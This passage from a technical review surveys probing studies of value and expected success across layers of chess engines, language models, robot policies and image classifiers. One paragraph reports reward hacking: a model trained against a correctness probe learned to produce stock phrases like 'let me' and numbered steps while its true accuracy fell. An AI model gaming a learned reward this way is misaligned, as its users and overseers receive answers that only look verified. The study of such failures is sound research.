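The probe for future moves is closer to the AlphaZero work, because Jenner and colleagues also trained a separate one for each layer. Its late peak resembles the rising curve for mate threats, and both targets depend on what could happen after the next move. But the mate-threat probe is linear and used positions from ordinary human games, whereas Leela's probe multiplies activations and used only puzzles that Leela had solved.

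A direct comparison would fit the same linear probes to both networks, on the same positions, to predict Stockfish's total, material and threats scores. Also probing for each network's own value estimate would show whether the material score becomes harder to read at the depth where that estimate becomes readable. It should if late layers merge material into an overall valuation.

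## Where is expected success readable in language models and robot policies?

Before a language model begins its answer, a probe on very early layers can predict whether the answer will be correct, but in one test it did only slightly better than a prediction based on the question's length. Predictions are much more accurate once the model has written its answer. In robot policies that learned by imitation, future success was easiest to read either in the part that processes images or in the language model that follows it. In some of these policies, the best place changed when the probe was tested on new tasks.

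Language models and robot policies output words or movements and usually have no value head. They therefore aren't directly trained to make value readable in the last layer, so there is little reason to expect value to be easiest to read in the late layers, as is expected in agents with a value head.

### What stands in for value

Suppose a language model answers a maths question and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each action is the next token. Without discounting, the value of a state is

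V(s) = 1 × P(correct | s) + 0 × P(wrong | s) = P(correct | s)

So value is the probability that the model will end up with the right answer if it carries on writing in its usual way.

Researchers also probe for other kinds of correctness. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) fits linear probes for the correctness of each option in a multiple-choice question. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) takes the activation just before the model answers and looks for the layers where the correct option is linearly readable. These probes predict which answer is correct, while a value probe predicts how likely the model is to give that answer. The two can differ if a layer represents the correct option but the model chooses another.

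When a program can't check answers, developers often use a reward model, a network trained to score texts, typically on human judgements of which of two texts is better. If a linear head produces the score, a depth curve for that score is informative only before the last layer, as with a linear value head. The experiments below instead use outcomes that a program can check.

For a robot, the equivalent of value is its chance of completing the task it is attempting.

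### Finding "value neurons" with temporal-difference errors

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, probed for the chance of a correct answer. Their main models were versions of Qwen-2.5 that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They fitted one probe per layer by minimizing the squares of its temporal-difference (TD) errors. A TD error is the change in estimated value from one step to the next:

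δₜ = γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) while the model is writing

δ_T = r − V(s_T) at the end

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the probe estimates a 40% chance of success from the question and 70% after the model finds a key step, and the answer turns out to be correct. Ignoring the discount, the error is +0.3 at the key step and +0.3 again at the end. A positive error means that things are going better than expected. The two errors add up to 0.6, which is the reward minus the first estimate.

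The discount factor was 0.99999, so a reward at the 16,000-token limit still kept 85% of its value. The estimates are therefore close to plain probabilities. The probe was a small network with 1,024 hidden units. Its success shows that such a network can easily extract the information, but not that the information is linearly readable.

Xu and colleagues tested each probe on the 20% of questions they had held out, using its estimate at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a question the model goes on to answer correctly than to one the model gets wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

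They then dropped the activation entries whose weights into the probe's hidden units had the smallest total absolute size, without refitting the remaining weights. In layers 2 to 4, AUC barely fell even when 99% of the entries were gone. They called the remaining 1% value neurons. The name is loose, because these are coordinates of the residual stream, and nobody has shown that they behave like biological neurons.

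The pruning result shows that a few coordinates are enough for the prediction, but the others may contain the same information, since a network can hold it in many places. Refitting the probe on a random 1% of coordinates would test more directly whether the chosen ones are special.

### Prediction by layer

Xu and colleagues found the same stability under pruning on maths, science, coding and instruction-following questions, and in versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi. They also tested layers 5, 6, 10, 14, 22 and 28 of a 28-layer Qwen model. Probes at these layers also kept or improved their scores as inputs were pruned. So some of the information is available from about 7% relative depth through the last layer.

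They claim that every tested layer contains a small predictive subset, which leaves open where prediction peaks. Their smaller datasets also have too few questions to locate a slight peak. MATH500, for example, has 500 competition problems and leaves 100 for testing. If the model solves 75 of these and the AUC is 0.7, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.06. Comparing layers on the same questions removes some of that noise, but a difference of a few hundredths would still be weak evidence that one layer predicts better than another.

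Xu and colleagues tested what a value probe can detect before Llama-3.1-8B starts to answer. They trained the probe on MATH500 and applied it to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where its AUC was 0.692. Question length alone gave 0.661, and the model's own stated confidence gave 0.640. Long questions tend to be harder, so much of this early "value" signal may reflect how difficult the question looks. That would also explain why layers as early as 2 to 4 are enough, since detecting a long or complicated question takes little processing.

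On Minerva Math, another set of maths problems, AUC at the last token of the finished response was mostly above 0.8 in four models, which Xu and colleagues describe as substantially higher than before generation. Position in the text therefore matters a great deal for this target, as the number of ticks did for the Sokoban agent's plan. Depth curves taken at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer measure different stages of the same computation.

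### What happens when the value neurons are removed?

To test whether value neurons matter for reasoning, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero and tested the model on MATH500. It normally solves 75.2% of the problems. The table shows the percentage it solved after this change, and after zeroing a random 1% instead.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
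|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |

The chosen coordinates are clearly important, but this doesn't show that they are important because they represent value. Every later layer receives the residual stream, so zeroing a coordinate that many layers depend on could leave the model unable to write sensible text, and that alone would reduce the share of problems it solves to about 1%.

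Some coordinates of the residual stream are much larger than others, and a random 1% will usually contain few of them. Xu and colleagues addressed part of this problem with four more controls at layer 2, each removing components already known to be unusually large or influential. Removing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate the distances between activations, did the most damage of the four. It lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on MATH500 and 11.4 on GSM8K, compared with 38.2 and 40.2 for value neurons. Large size alone seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. A stricter control would remove other coordinates that match the value neurons in number and typical size.

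Removing the value neurons also lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 82.2% to 66.2%, although the probe that selected them had been trained on maths. The drop could mean that many tasks share a signal of success, or that removing the neurons damaged the model more generally. Measuring the quality of the model's text, or its accuracy on a task that needs no estimate of success, would help to distinguish these explanations. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and list large activations as an unresolved confound, along with the probe's stability across repeated samples of the model's answers. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication.

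### "Dopamine neurons"

In animals, dopamine neurons respond to the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. Xu and colleagues looked for coordinates with a similar pattern in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. They took problems where the value probe's first estimate was badly wrong and chose 50 coordinates per layer that rose when the model unexpectedly succeeded and dipped when it unexpectedly failed.

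Their main example is coordinate 1,517 in layer 5. On one problem with a low first estimate, its value jumped around the 300th token, where the model derived a key result, and again near the final answer. On another problem with a high first estimate, its value fell between the 400th and 600th tokens, where the model made a mistake. These examples are weak evidence because the researchers chose the coordinate for showing this pattern. The same coordinate also came up in a separate search on Minerva Math, which is somewhat better evidence.

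The average relationship is modest. In the 7-billion-weight model, the rank correlation for predicted TD errors, averaged over all layers and three random seeds, was at most 0.28 at each of the four thresholds tested. The thresholds set how large an error had to be to count. Still, using a dopamine probe trained on MATH500 to guide Llama's search for solutions raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 94.4%. Another method of scoring each step reached 92.8%.

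Xu and colleagues also zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers and found that coordinate 1,517 lost its characteristic peaks and dips. Zeroing a random 20% changed it little. They conclude that the two kinds of neuron are closely related. But removing only 1% of value neurons severely impaired the smaller model's reasoning, so removing 20% would probably disturb many signals unrelated to expected reward. Tracking some of those unrelated coordinates in the same layer would show whether the effect is specific to coordinate 1,517.

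### Correctness after the reasoning

Probes do much better when they can use the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) fitted probes to the activations of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. For the largest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the AUC was above 0.9 on AIME, a difficult maths competition. In many cases the best probe design found was purely linear, so correctness was linearly readable. Probes worked better for larger models, and better on maths than on logic puzzles.

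A correctness probe may rely on something that merely accompanies correct answers, such as how far the model has got through its reasoning. According to *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes at about 29%, 57% and 86% relative depth can recover this progress, although less well in longer texts. A value probe tested on a mix of early and late positions can therefore score well by detecting progress alone. Testing every answer at the same point, such as its last token, reduces this problem.

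Another candidate is the format of the question. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) probed for three kinds of reasoning in a network with 41 layers. Accuracy rose steadily from near chance to 100% at layer 32. Differences in task format explained the whole result, though the steady rise could easily be mistaken for a concept forming gradually. Correctness probes could also be detecting format if hard and easy questions come from sources with different formats.

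The style of the answer can also mislead a probe. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.98. They then trained the model further, using the probe's output as the reward. The probe's average output rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the average score from a program that checked the equations fell from 0.57 to 0.32.

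A second run started from the model before reinforcement learning. By the end, every solution contained at least three of seven stock features, such as "let me" and numbered steps, but only 8% were correct. The probe had apparently learned to detect a style that went with correct answers in its training data, and the model learned to produce that style without the arithmetic. The original AUC may therefore partly measure how readable the style is, though this doesn't make the AUC wrong.

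### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

In the same project, Yeung and Ramaswamy took their model, which had already learned from example solutions, and compared it before and after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was the program's verdict on each solution. The table gives the AUC of linear probes at layer 16.

| Where in the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
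| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Words that express confidence, such as "verified" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Random positions in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

After reinforcement learning, correctness was easier to read at the end of the reasoning but slightly harder to read at expressions of confidence. Most of the readability was there before reinforcement learning, and a probe fitted to the earlier model's activations reached 0.953 on the later model. Reinforcement learning also changed the solutions, so the later model's right and wrong solutions may simply be easier to tell apart.

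Xu and colleagues also identified value neurons in the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B and in two versions that different teams had trained with reinforcement learning. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of equal size share a fraction f of their members, this measure equals f/(2 − f).

For the top 1% of coordinates, averaged over layers 2 to 4, the overlap score was 0.283 and 0.290 between the base model and the two trained models, and 0.236 between the trained models. By the formula, the base model shares about 44% of its value neurons with each trained model, versus the 1% expected by chance, so reinforcement learning apparently did not create these neurons from scratch.

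But the overlap may have little to do with value. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a network's structure in place, so a neuron with unusually large activations in the base model will probably have them in both fine-tuned models too, and probes for many targets might select it. One could test this by comparing the value neurons with those selected by a probe for an unrelated target, such as the language of the question.

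Features that differ between a base model and its trained version need not explain the change in behaviour. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model with a version trained on maths by reinforcement learning. They used a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of two models with one shared set of features, to find features specific to one of the models. These features reappeared when they repeated the training from new random starting points, but removing them had no detectably greater effect on the task than removing random features of matched size. The same kind of control would strengthen the value-neuron ablations.

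None of these comparisons shows whether reinforcement learning moves the peak. Yeung and Ramaswamy probed only layers 12, 16 and 20 and reported mainly on layer 16, while Xu and colleagues averaged their overlap figures over three early layers. The finetuning results for vision transformers suggest that the peak should move later if training makes the last layer predict success. Rewarding correct answers doesn't directly train the last layer to predict success, because that layer still has to produce the next token.

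### Robot policies that learned by imitation

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It usually consists of a vision encoder, a language model that combines the image features with the instruction, and a part that produces actions. Developers train it to imitate recorded movements, and the loss doesn't include reward or success. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) asked whether success can still be read from such models.

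They used 1,400 successful and failed attempts at ten simulated tasks from the benchmark LIBERO-Goal, such as pushing a plate or putting a wine bottle on a rack. The attempts gave them 311,719 frames. For a successful attempt of T steps, the target at step t was

vₜ = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

The return rises to 1 at the last step of a successful attempt and is 0 throughout a failed one. Like any recorded return, it is a noisy stand-in for value.

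Most of the variation in this target probably comes from the difference between success and failure. If successes lasted 150 steps and made up half of the frames, a probe that distinguished successful from failed attempts but did not track time would reach an R² of about 0.73.

Zhang and colleagues fitted linear probes with a penalty on large weights. They tested the probes on new attempts at tasks in the fitting data (the demonstration split) and on tasks left out of that data entirely (the task split). The table gives the place in each model where the probes performed best, with the R² there.

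| Features | Best place, new demonstrations | R² | Best place, new tasks | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Language layer 7 | 0.756 | Vision backbone | 0.551 |
| OpenVLA | Language layer 7 | 0.755 | Vision backbone | 0.549 |
| Pi0.5 | Vision encoder | 0.738 | Vision encoder | 0.551 |
| OpenVLA-v0.1 | Language layer 20 | 0.735 | Language layer 20 | 0.543 |
| SmolVLA | Final language output | 0.703 | Language layer 16 | 0.526 |
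| DINOv2 (vision only) | Its output | 0.690 | Its output | 0.510 |
| CLIP (images and text) | Its output | 0.675 | Its output | 0.510 |
| Random projection | – | 0.557 | – | 0.392 |
| Pi0 | Final language output | 0.304 | Vision encoder | 0.070 |
| Robot's joint and gripper state | – | 0.201 | – | 0.111 |
| Progress through the attempt | – | 0.033 | – | 0.030 |
| Task identity | – | −0.001 | – | −0.002 |

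A random projection, which mixes the data with random weights, recovers more than half of the variance for new demonstrations. The trained networks raise this fraction by at most 0.20 for new demonstrations and 0.16 for new tasks. DINOv2 and CLIP, which never learned to control a robot, come close to the robot policies. Most of the readable information about success therefore seems to be visible in the scene, without a policy to compute it.

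Pi0 scores far below both the random projection and its successor, Pi0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its features are so specialized for producing actions that they have lost information about success. This is possible, but scores this low could also come from a problem in extracting the features, which would be worth ruling out first.

### Why the best layer changes with the split

In OpenVLA, the best place to probe moves from language layer 7 to the vision backbone when the tasks are missing from the probe's fitting data. A likely reason is that the language model combines the image with the instruction. For a familiar task, the probe can learn what success looks like for that instruction, such as the plate being near the stove. The weights it learns for these combinations are useless for a new task and may even mislead the probe. Vision features contain less information about the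 task but more that carries over to new tasks, such as whether the gripper is holding something.

This explanation fits the earlier finding that unfamiliar data moves the peak towards the input. The best place also moved to the vision part in OpenVLA-OFT and Pi0, and it did not move later in any policy. On a second benchmark, CALVIN-D, OpenVLA's best layer moved from 20 to 7. But OpenVLA-v0.1 did best at layer 20 with both splits. OpenVLA-OFT is also a finetuned version of OpenVLA, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models. Zhang and colleagues give only the best place for each policy, so the change could reflect a small difference in performance between two places. With ten tasks in all, the result may also depend on which ones they held out.

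The probes don't transfer reliably to new tasks on other benchmarks. On CALVIN-D, R² for OpenVLA fell from 0.30 to 0.04 when the tasks were new. On a third benchmark, RobotWin, R² for Pi0.5's vision encoder was 0.87 on new demonstrations and −0.85 on new tasks. A curve based only on held-out demonstrations would not have shown this failure.

### A success signal that may ignore the instruction

A probe might score well by detecting how much time has passed or which task the robot is doing. To rule out both, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.2. Their main Pi0.5 probe scored the better frame higher in 94% of 4,605 pairs, compared with 50% with shuffled labels. So the probe can detect which of two attempts at the same stage is going better. They ran this test only on the Pi0.5 probes, and we don't know how well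 a random projection would do.

A true value also depends on the goal. A robot holding a wine bottle is likely to succeed if the instruction is to put the bottle on the rack, but much less likely if the instruction is to open a drawer. Yet the features of Pi0.5's vision encoder did not change when the researchers swapped the instruction. The highest-scoring probe for Pi0.5 reads these features, so it can't take the instruction into account. It can still predict success in the recorded data because the robot's movements usually reveal which task it is attempting.

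A probe on the final output of Pi0.5's language model responds to the instruction, but often in the wrong direction. Its score was higher with the correct instruction than with a swapped one in 91% of pairs for the wine rack task, but in only 9% for opening the top drawer and 54% over all tasks. The target in these recordings always refers to the task the robot was attempting, so fitting never penalizes a probe for ignoring a mismatched instruction. Adding frames with swapped instructions and a target of 0 to the fitting data would test whether the language layers can represent success at a particular goal.

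### Using the probe to choose actions

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to help Pi0.5 choose its actions. At each planning step, they sampled 16 action sequences from the policy. They ran the first five actions of each sequence in the simulator and recorded whether the task was complete, the simulator's reward, and the probe's score for the resulting frame. If any sequences completed the task, they picked the one of those with the highest probe score. Otherwise, they rescaled the rewards and probe scores separately across the 16 sequences, added them, and picked the sequence with the highest total. They then reset the simulator and carried out the chosen five actions.

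The table gives success rates in per cent on three tasks that Pi0.5 finds hard.

| Task | Attempts per method | Usual decoding | Random choice of 16 | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 300 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 44.3 |
| Wine rack | 300 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| Open middle drawer | 150 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 39.3 |

Guided choice beat random choice on the plate task (p = 0.003) and the wine rack task (p = 0.026), but made little difference on the drawer task. When the three tasks were pooled, with 450 attempts per method, the advantage was borderline (p = 0.06). Random choice is the fairer baseline because, on the plate task, sampling different actions accounted for 7 of the 17.7 points the guided method gained over usual decoding. The guided method took about twice as long as random choice and more than 20 times as long as usual decoding.

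The gain can't all be attributed to the probe, because the selector also used the simulator to check whether a sequence would complete the task within five actions and what reward it would earn. If the simulator gives no reward before completion, the selector ranks unsuccessful sequences by the probe score alone, and most choices in an attempt would be among such sequences. Running the same selector without the probe score would show how much the probe contributes.

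The probe in this experiment used the final output of Pi0.5's language model, although the vision encoder had the higher R² in the offline tests. Repeating the experiment with probes on several layers would show whether the layer where success is easiest to read is also the best one for choosing actions.

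## How does the architecture move the peak?

Architecture mostly changes the depth curve for targets that the network doesn't need at its output. In the best-matched comparisons, adding layers and shrinking the image early both made probes for unfamiliar classes lose more accuracy in late layers. Removing residual connections had a similar but apparently smaller effect. Neither convolutional networks nor transformers were consistently better at keeping such targets readable.

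Training can matter as much as architecture. As described earlier, finetuning alone moved the peak of a vision transformer to its last layers. A difference between two architectures is therefore hard to interpret if their training also differs.

### Extra layers come after the classes are readable

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained three types of classifier on CIFAR-10 and similar sets of small photographs. The first, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is a stack of layers in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before. The second, VGG, is a convolutional network without residual connections, and the third is a ResNet.

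For each network, they looked for the layer where a linear probe for the classes reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. This saturation layer usually comes before the peak, because probe accuracy can still rise slightly in later layers. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

| Network | Layers | 95% of final accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 98%, CIFAR-10 | 95%, CIFAR-100 |
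|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | Layer 4 (31%) | Layer 5 | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | Layer 7 (37%) | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | Layer 20 (59%) | Layer 29 | Layer 29 |

When Masarczyk and colleagues varied the depth of the MLP from 6 to 12 layers, the saturation layer stayed at layer 4, so its relative depth fell from 67% to 33%. VGG-16 and VGG-19 also saturated at the same layer, the seventh. The task seems to take a certain number of nonlinear steps, and a deeper network has more layers left over. Because the number of layers needed stayed the same within each family, comparing the networks by relative depth alone could wrongly suggest that deeper ones make the classes readable sooner.

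The three types are harder to compare because the MLPs trained for 1,000 passes over the data and the other networks for about 160, with different optimizer settings. VGG-19 and ResNet-34 had nearly identical settings, so training is unlikely to explain why ResNet-34 saturates so much later than VGG-19. ResNet-34's saturation layer also depends more on the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold from 95% to 98% moves it by nine layers, because the curve approaches its final level slowly.

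The evidence on width is weak. Masarczyk and colleagues tested networks with a quarter of the standard number of channels, the standard number, and twice that number. As width increased, the saturation layer went from 8 to 7 to 7 in VGG-19, from 15 to 13 to 13 in ResNet-18, and from 24 to 20 and back to 24 in ResNet-34. They conclude that wider networks generally use fewer layers to make the classes readable, but that ResNet-34 is an exception. However, the paper gives both 29 and 31 as the saturation layer of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, so a shift of one or two layers may be noise.

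The number of classes has a larger effect, at least in ResNet-34, which saturated at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and layer 29 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The two datasets have the same number of training images, all the same size. In VGG-19, the saturation layer differed by only one between them. The number of images seems to matter less, since VGG-19 saturated at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which also has 10 classes but about three times as many training images.

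### Why unfamiliar classes become harder to read

For classes the network never learned, probe accuracy peaks before the last layer. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes of CIFAR-100. The peak was usually at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy fell from there on. Accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

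They link the fall to a loss of directions in the activations. At each layer, they counted the directions with at least a thousandth of the variance of the main direction. In the MLP and VGG-19, this count fell across the tunnel to about the number of classes.

A short argument shows why this would hurt other targets. The best linear prediction of a target is its projection onto the directions in which the activations vary. If there are k such directions, the R² values of any set of uncorrelated targets can therefore add up to at most k:

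R²(y₁) + R²(y₂) + … ≤ k

A layer with thousands of units has the same limit if its activations vary in only ten directions. Training on ten classes uses nearly all of those directions, so probes for other classes depend on whatever information about them the same directions happen to contain. In practice the limit is less strict, because directions below the threshold can still contain information that a probe with large weights could use.

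Masarczyk and colleagues studied only image classifiers. If agents compress their late layers in the same way, they could lose even more information than classifiers do, because a linear value head needs only one direction and a linear policy head needs at most one per action. This would fit the results for Atari agents, where little about the state of the game could be read from the last layer.

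### A larger study limits the claim

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested the tunnel effect with 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. Most of the networks learned ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, from images of between 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 pixels. For each network, they fitted probes on eight unfamiliar datasets and calculated the share of accuracy kept:

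r = 100 × (accuracy at the last layer before the classifier) / (accuracy at the best layer)

If the peak is at the end, r is 100. Averaged over the eight datasets, r was below 80 for 39 of the 64 networks and at least 95 for only four. Harun and colleagues conclude that the effect is not universal, although it was common in their collection. Of the eight widely used networks they downloaded, which had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only the two ResNet-50s showed it, and only weakly.

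They also found that the saturation layer can poorly predict the peak for another target. In a 17-layer VGG trained on 32 by 32 images, probes for the network's own classes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets began to fall at layer 9. When they trained the same design on 224 by 224 versions of the images, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets began to fall at layer 13.

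The next table gives the average share of accuracy kept in several of their paired comparisons. Augmentation means randomly cropping and flipping the training images.

| Change | What else differs | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| VGG from 11 to 17 layers | Number of weights | 89% → 69% |
| Early pooling added to VGG | Size of the later grids | 84% → 65% |
| 17-layer VGG to ResNet-18 | Size of the first filters, residual connections, learning rate | 77% → 67% |
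| 11-layer VGG to ResNet-34 | Depth, size of the first filters, residual connections, learning rate | 87% → 63% |
| Augmentation added | Length of training, in some pairs | 64% → 78% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating an architectural change. The depth result agrees with the MLP experiment, since a network with more layers after the useful ones can discard more of the information it doesn't need for its own classes. Harun and colleagues present the third row as a test of larger first filters and the fourth as a test of more weights per training image. Both comparisons also add residual connections, so we can't tell which difference caused the loss. The last row shows that a change in training can have an effect of similar size. In one network, augmentation moved the start of the fall from layer 14 to layer 22.

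Harun and colleagues also varied the number of classes, dividing a training set of 10,000 images into 10, 50 or 100. More classes greatly reduced the tunnel effect, whereas adding images to a fixed set of 100 classes changed it little. They propose that the extractor grows as the training data becomes more diverse, until no tunnel is left.

The two groups disagree on whether the late layers are task-specific. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the network after each task. Combining the first extractor with the second tunnel barely changed accuracy on the first task, from 92.0% to 92.5%. Harun and colleagues did the same with ResNet-18 and two halves of ImageNet-100, and accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.6% on small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% on large ones. Since the architecture, the images and the number of classes all differ,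 we can't tell which explains the disagreement.

Even in the original experiments, the network performed significantly worse when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers to their weights from before training. So a flat stretch of a depth curve doesn't mean that the network could do without what those layers learned.

### Residual connections: the two signs with a second layer

The two-sign example from the first section can show how a residual connection changes a curve. Suppose an agent sees x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1. Its reward is the product x₁x₂, plus 1 if it goes right when x₁ is positive or left when x₁ is negative. The best action depends only on x₁. With a discount factor of 0, the value under the best policy is x₁x₂ + 1, so probing for value is the same as probing for the product.

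The original hidden layer can't support this policy, because it loses track of which sign is positive when the two differ. We need a third unit for x₁, and a fourth that stays empty for now:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = relu(−x₁ − x₂), h₃ = relu(x₁), h₄ = 0

A linear probe still recovers the product from this layer as h₁ + h₂ − 1. The unit h₃ is 1 if the agent should go right and 0 if it should go left.

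If we add a plain second layer with a single unit, and the network has only a policy head, training can produce the unit a = h₃, which is all the policy needs. The product is +1 half the time whether a is 1 or 0, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict it from a, and R² is 0.

A residual second layer outputs z² = z¹ + g(z¹), where z¹ = (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄). Suppose g copies the action, h₃, into the fourth place, which is empty (h₄ = 0), so g(z¹) = (0, 0, 0, h₃). Then z² = (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₃), and the probe that worked on the first layer also works on the second.

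A value head changes the outcome for a plain layer. If the head is linear and has to output x₁x₂ + 1, the second layer must keep the product readable. A plain layer with two units can do this by outputting h₃ and h₁ + h₂.

| Second layer | Heads | R² at input | R² at layer 1 | R² at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one unit | Policy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Residual, four units | Policy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
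| Plain, two units | Policy and value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The peak is at layer 1 in the first row, and the layers tie in the other two. Either type of layer could produce a different curve. A plain layer with four units could copy everything, and a residual layer could erase the product by writing −h₁ and −h₂ into the first two places. The two types differ in their starting point, because with all weights at zero a plain layer outputs only zeros, while a residual layer passes on its input unchanged.

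Masarczyk and colleagues tested this more directly by training ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with and without residual connections. Without these connections, probe accuracy on the classes the network was trained on leveled off two layers earlier, and accuracy on classes it hadn't seen fell more steeply in late layers. The steeper fall is what we would expect from the example.

The change is only two layers, or about 6% of ResNet-34's depth, while the gap between VGG-19 and ResNet-34 is 22 percentage points in relative depth. Most of that gap probably comes from other differences between the two designs. The measurement is also coarse. The ResNet results come from the second layer of each two-layer block, so a shift of two layers is just one step between neighbouring probes.

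In the standard ResNet-34, accuracy on unfamiliar classes briefly recovered at layer 29, the end of the second-to-last stage, and the number of directions spiked there too. Removing the residual connections eliminated this spike, and Masarczyk and colleagues suggest that the recovery in accuracy also depends on those connections. A residual network can therefore have a second, smaller peak late in its curve.

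### A skip connection that left half the layers unused

A residual connection that bypasses many layers can make a layer's probe score misleading. Alain and Bengio deliberately built a bad network for recognizing MNIST digits, with 128 ordinary layers of 128 units. It was too deep to train in the usual way, so they added a connection that bypassed the first half.

The network could now learn, but probes showed that still no useful signal passed through its first half, even though the weights there weren't zero. The loss alone would not have revealed the problem, since training had apparently succeeded.

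In such a network, any peak for the digits will be at more than 50% relative depth. But the useful computation takes up only 64 layers, and the same peak may be near the beginning of those. Alain and Bengio chose an extreme case, and ordinary residual connections bypass only a few layers each. Still, before comparing relative depths, it is worth checking whether probe scores change at all over the early part of each network.

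### Shared and separate networks for policy and value

Many reinforcement-learning agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. They can share a torso, or each can have a network of its own. A narrow shared layer may force a compromise. Suppose the second layer in the example above had one unit for both heads, with the output

u = h₃ + h₁ + h₂

The unit takes a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each of the four possible inputs, so it loses no information. But a linear probe on u reaches an R² of only 0.8 for the product and 0.2 for x₁. These add up to 1, the most that one direction allows, so improving the R² for the value head lowers it for the policy head unless the layer gets a second unit.

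Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the actor and critic need different information even when the network has enough units for both. In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor only needs to distinguish situations where it should accept from those where it should reject. The critic needs to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left. If each representation keeps only what its own task requires, the critic's contains no information about whether the current part is defective.

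They then compared versions of three algorithms, including PPO, with shared and separate actor and critic representations on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. They estimated the mutual information between the final representation Z, the activation just before the heads, and four other quantities. The table shows how these estimates changed in PPO when the actor and critic had separate representations.

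| Information in Z about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The discounted reward that followed (V) | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The action taken, given Z at two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Z at the next step | −96% | +324% |

Most of these changes fit the theory. The critic's representation became more informative about levels and about what comes next, while the actor's became more informative about actions. Unexpectedly, information about value rose almost as much in the actor as in the critic, although nothing in the separate version trains the actor to predict value.

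Garcin and colleagues trace this increase to the data. An agent's choices determine which screens it sees, and the screens seen by agents with a separate critic contained more information about value. To correct for this, they divided the information in Z by the information in the observations O:

C = I(Z; V) / I(O; V)

C was 89.3% for the shared representation and 90.1% for the separate actor, a difference well within the standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the actor had not become better at extracting value. C was 93.7% for the critic, so most of the critic's increase probably also came from the data. But the share of information about the level fell from 65.2% in the shared representation to 52.3% in the separate actor.

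A researcher who compares depth curves from each agent's own games will mix two effects. Value may be easier to read in one agent because its layers represent value better, or because its games make value easier to predict. Running the same recorded observations through both agents would remove the second effect.

Some of the differences may come from training. The shared network made three passes over each batch of data for both tasks, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic nine. The separate version also has two networks' worth of weights. Garcin and colleagues found that it still outperformed a shared network with four times as many weights, so size is not the main reason it plays better, though it could still be the main reason the representations changed.

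The measure also differs from a linear probe in that its estimator compares distances between activations and their nearest neighbours, so it can detect relationships that no linear probe could use. The estimator is unreliable for very long vectors such as images, and its estimate was sometimes lower for the observation than for the representation computed from it. That is impossible for true mutual information, so Garcin and colleagues capped C at 1.

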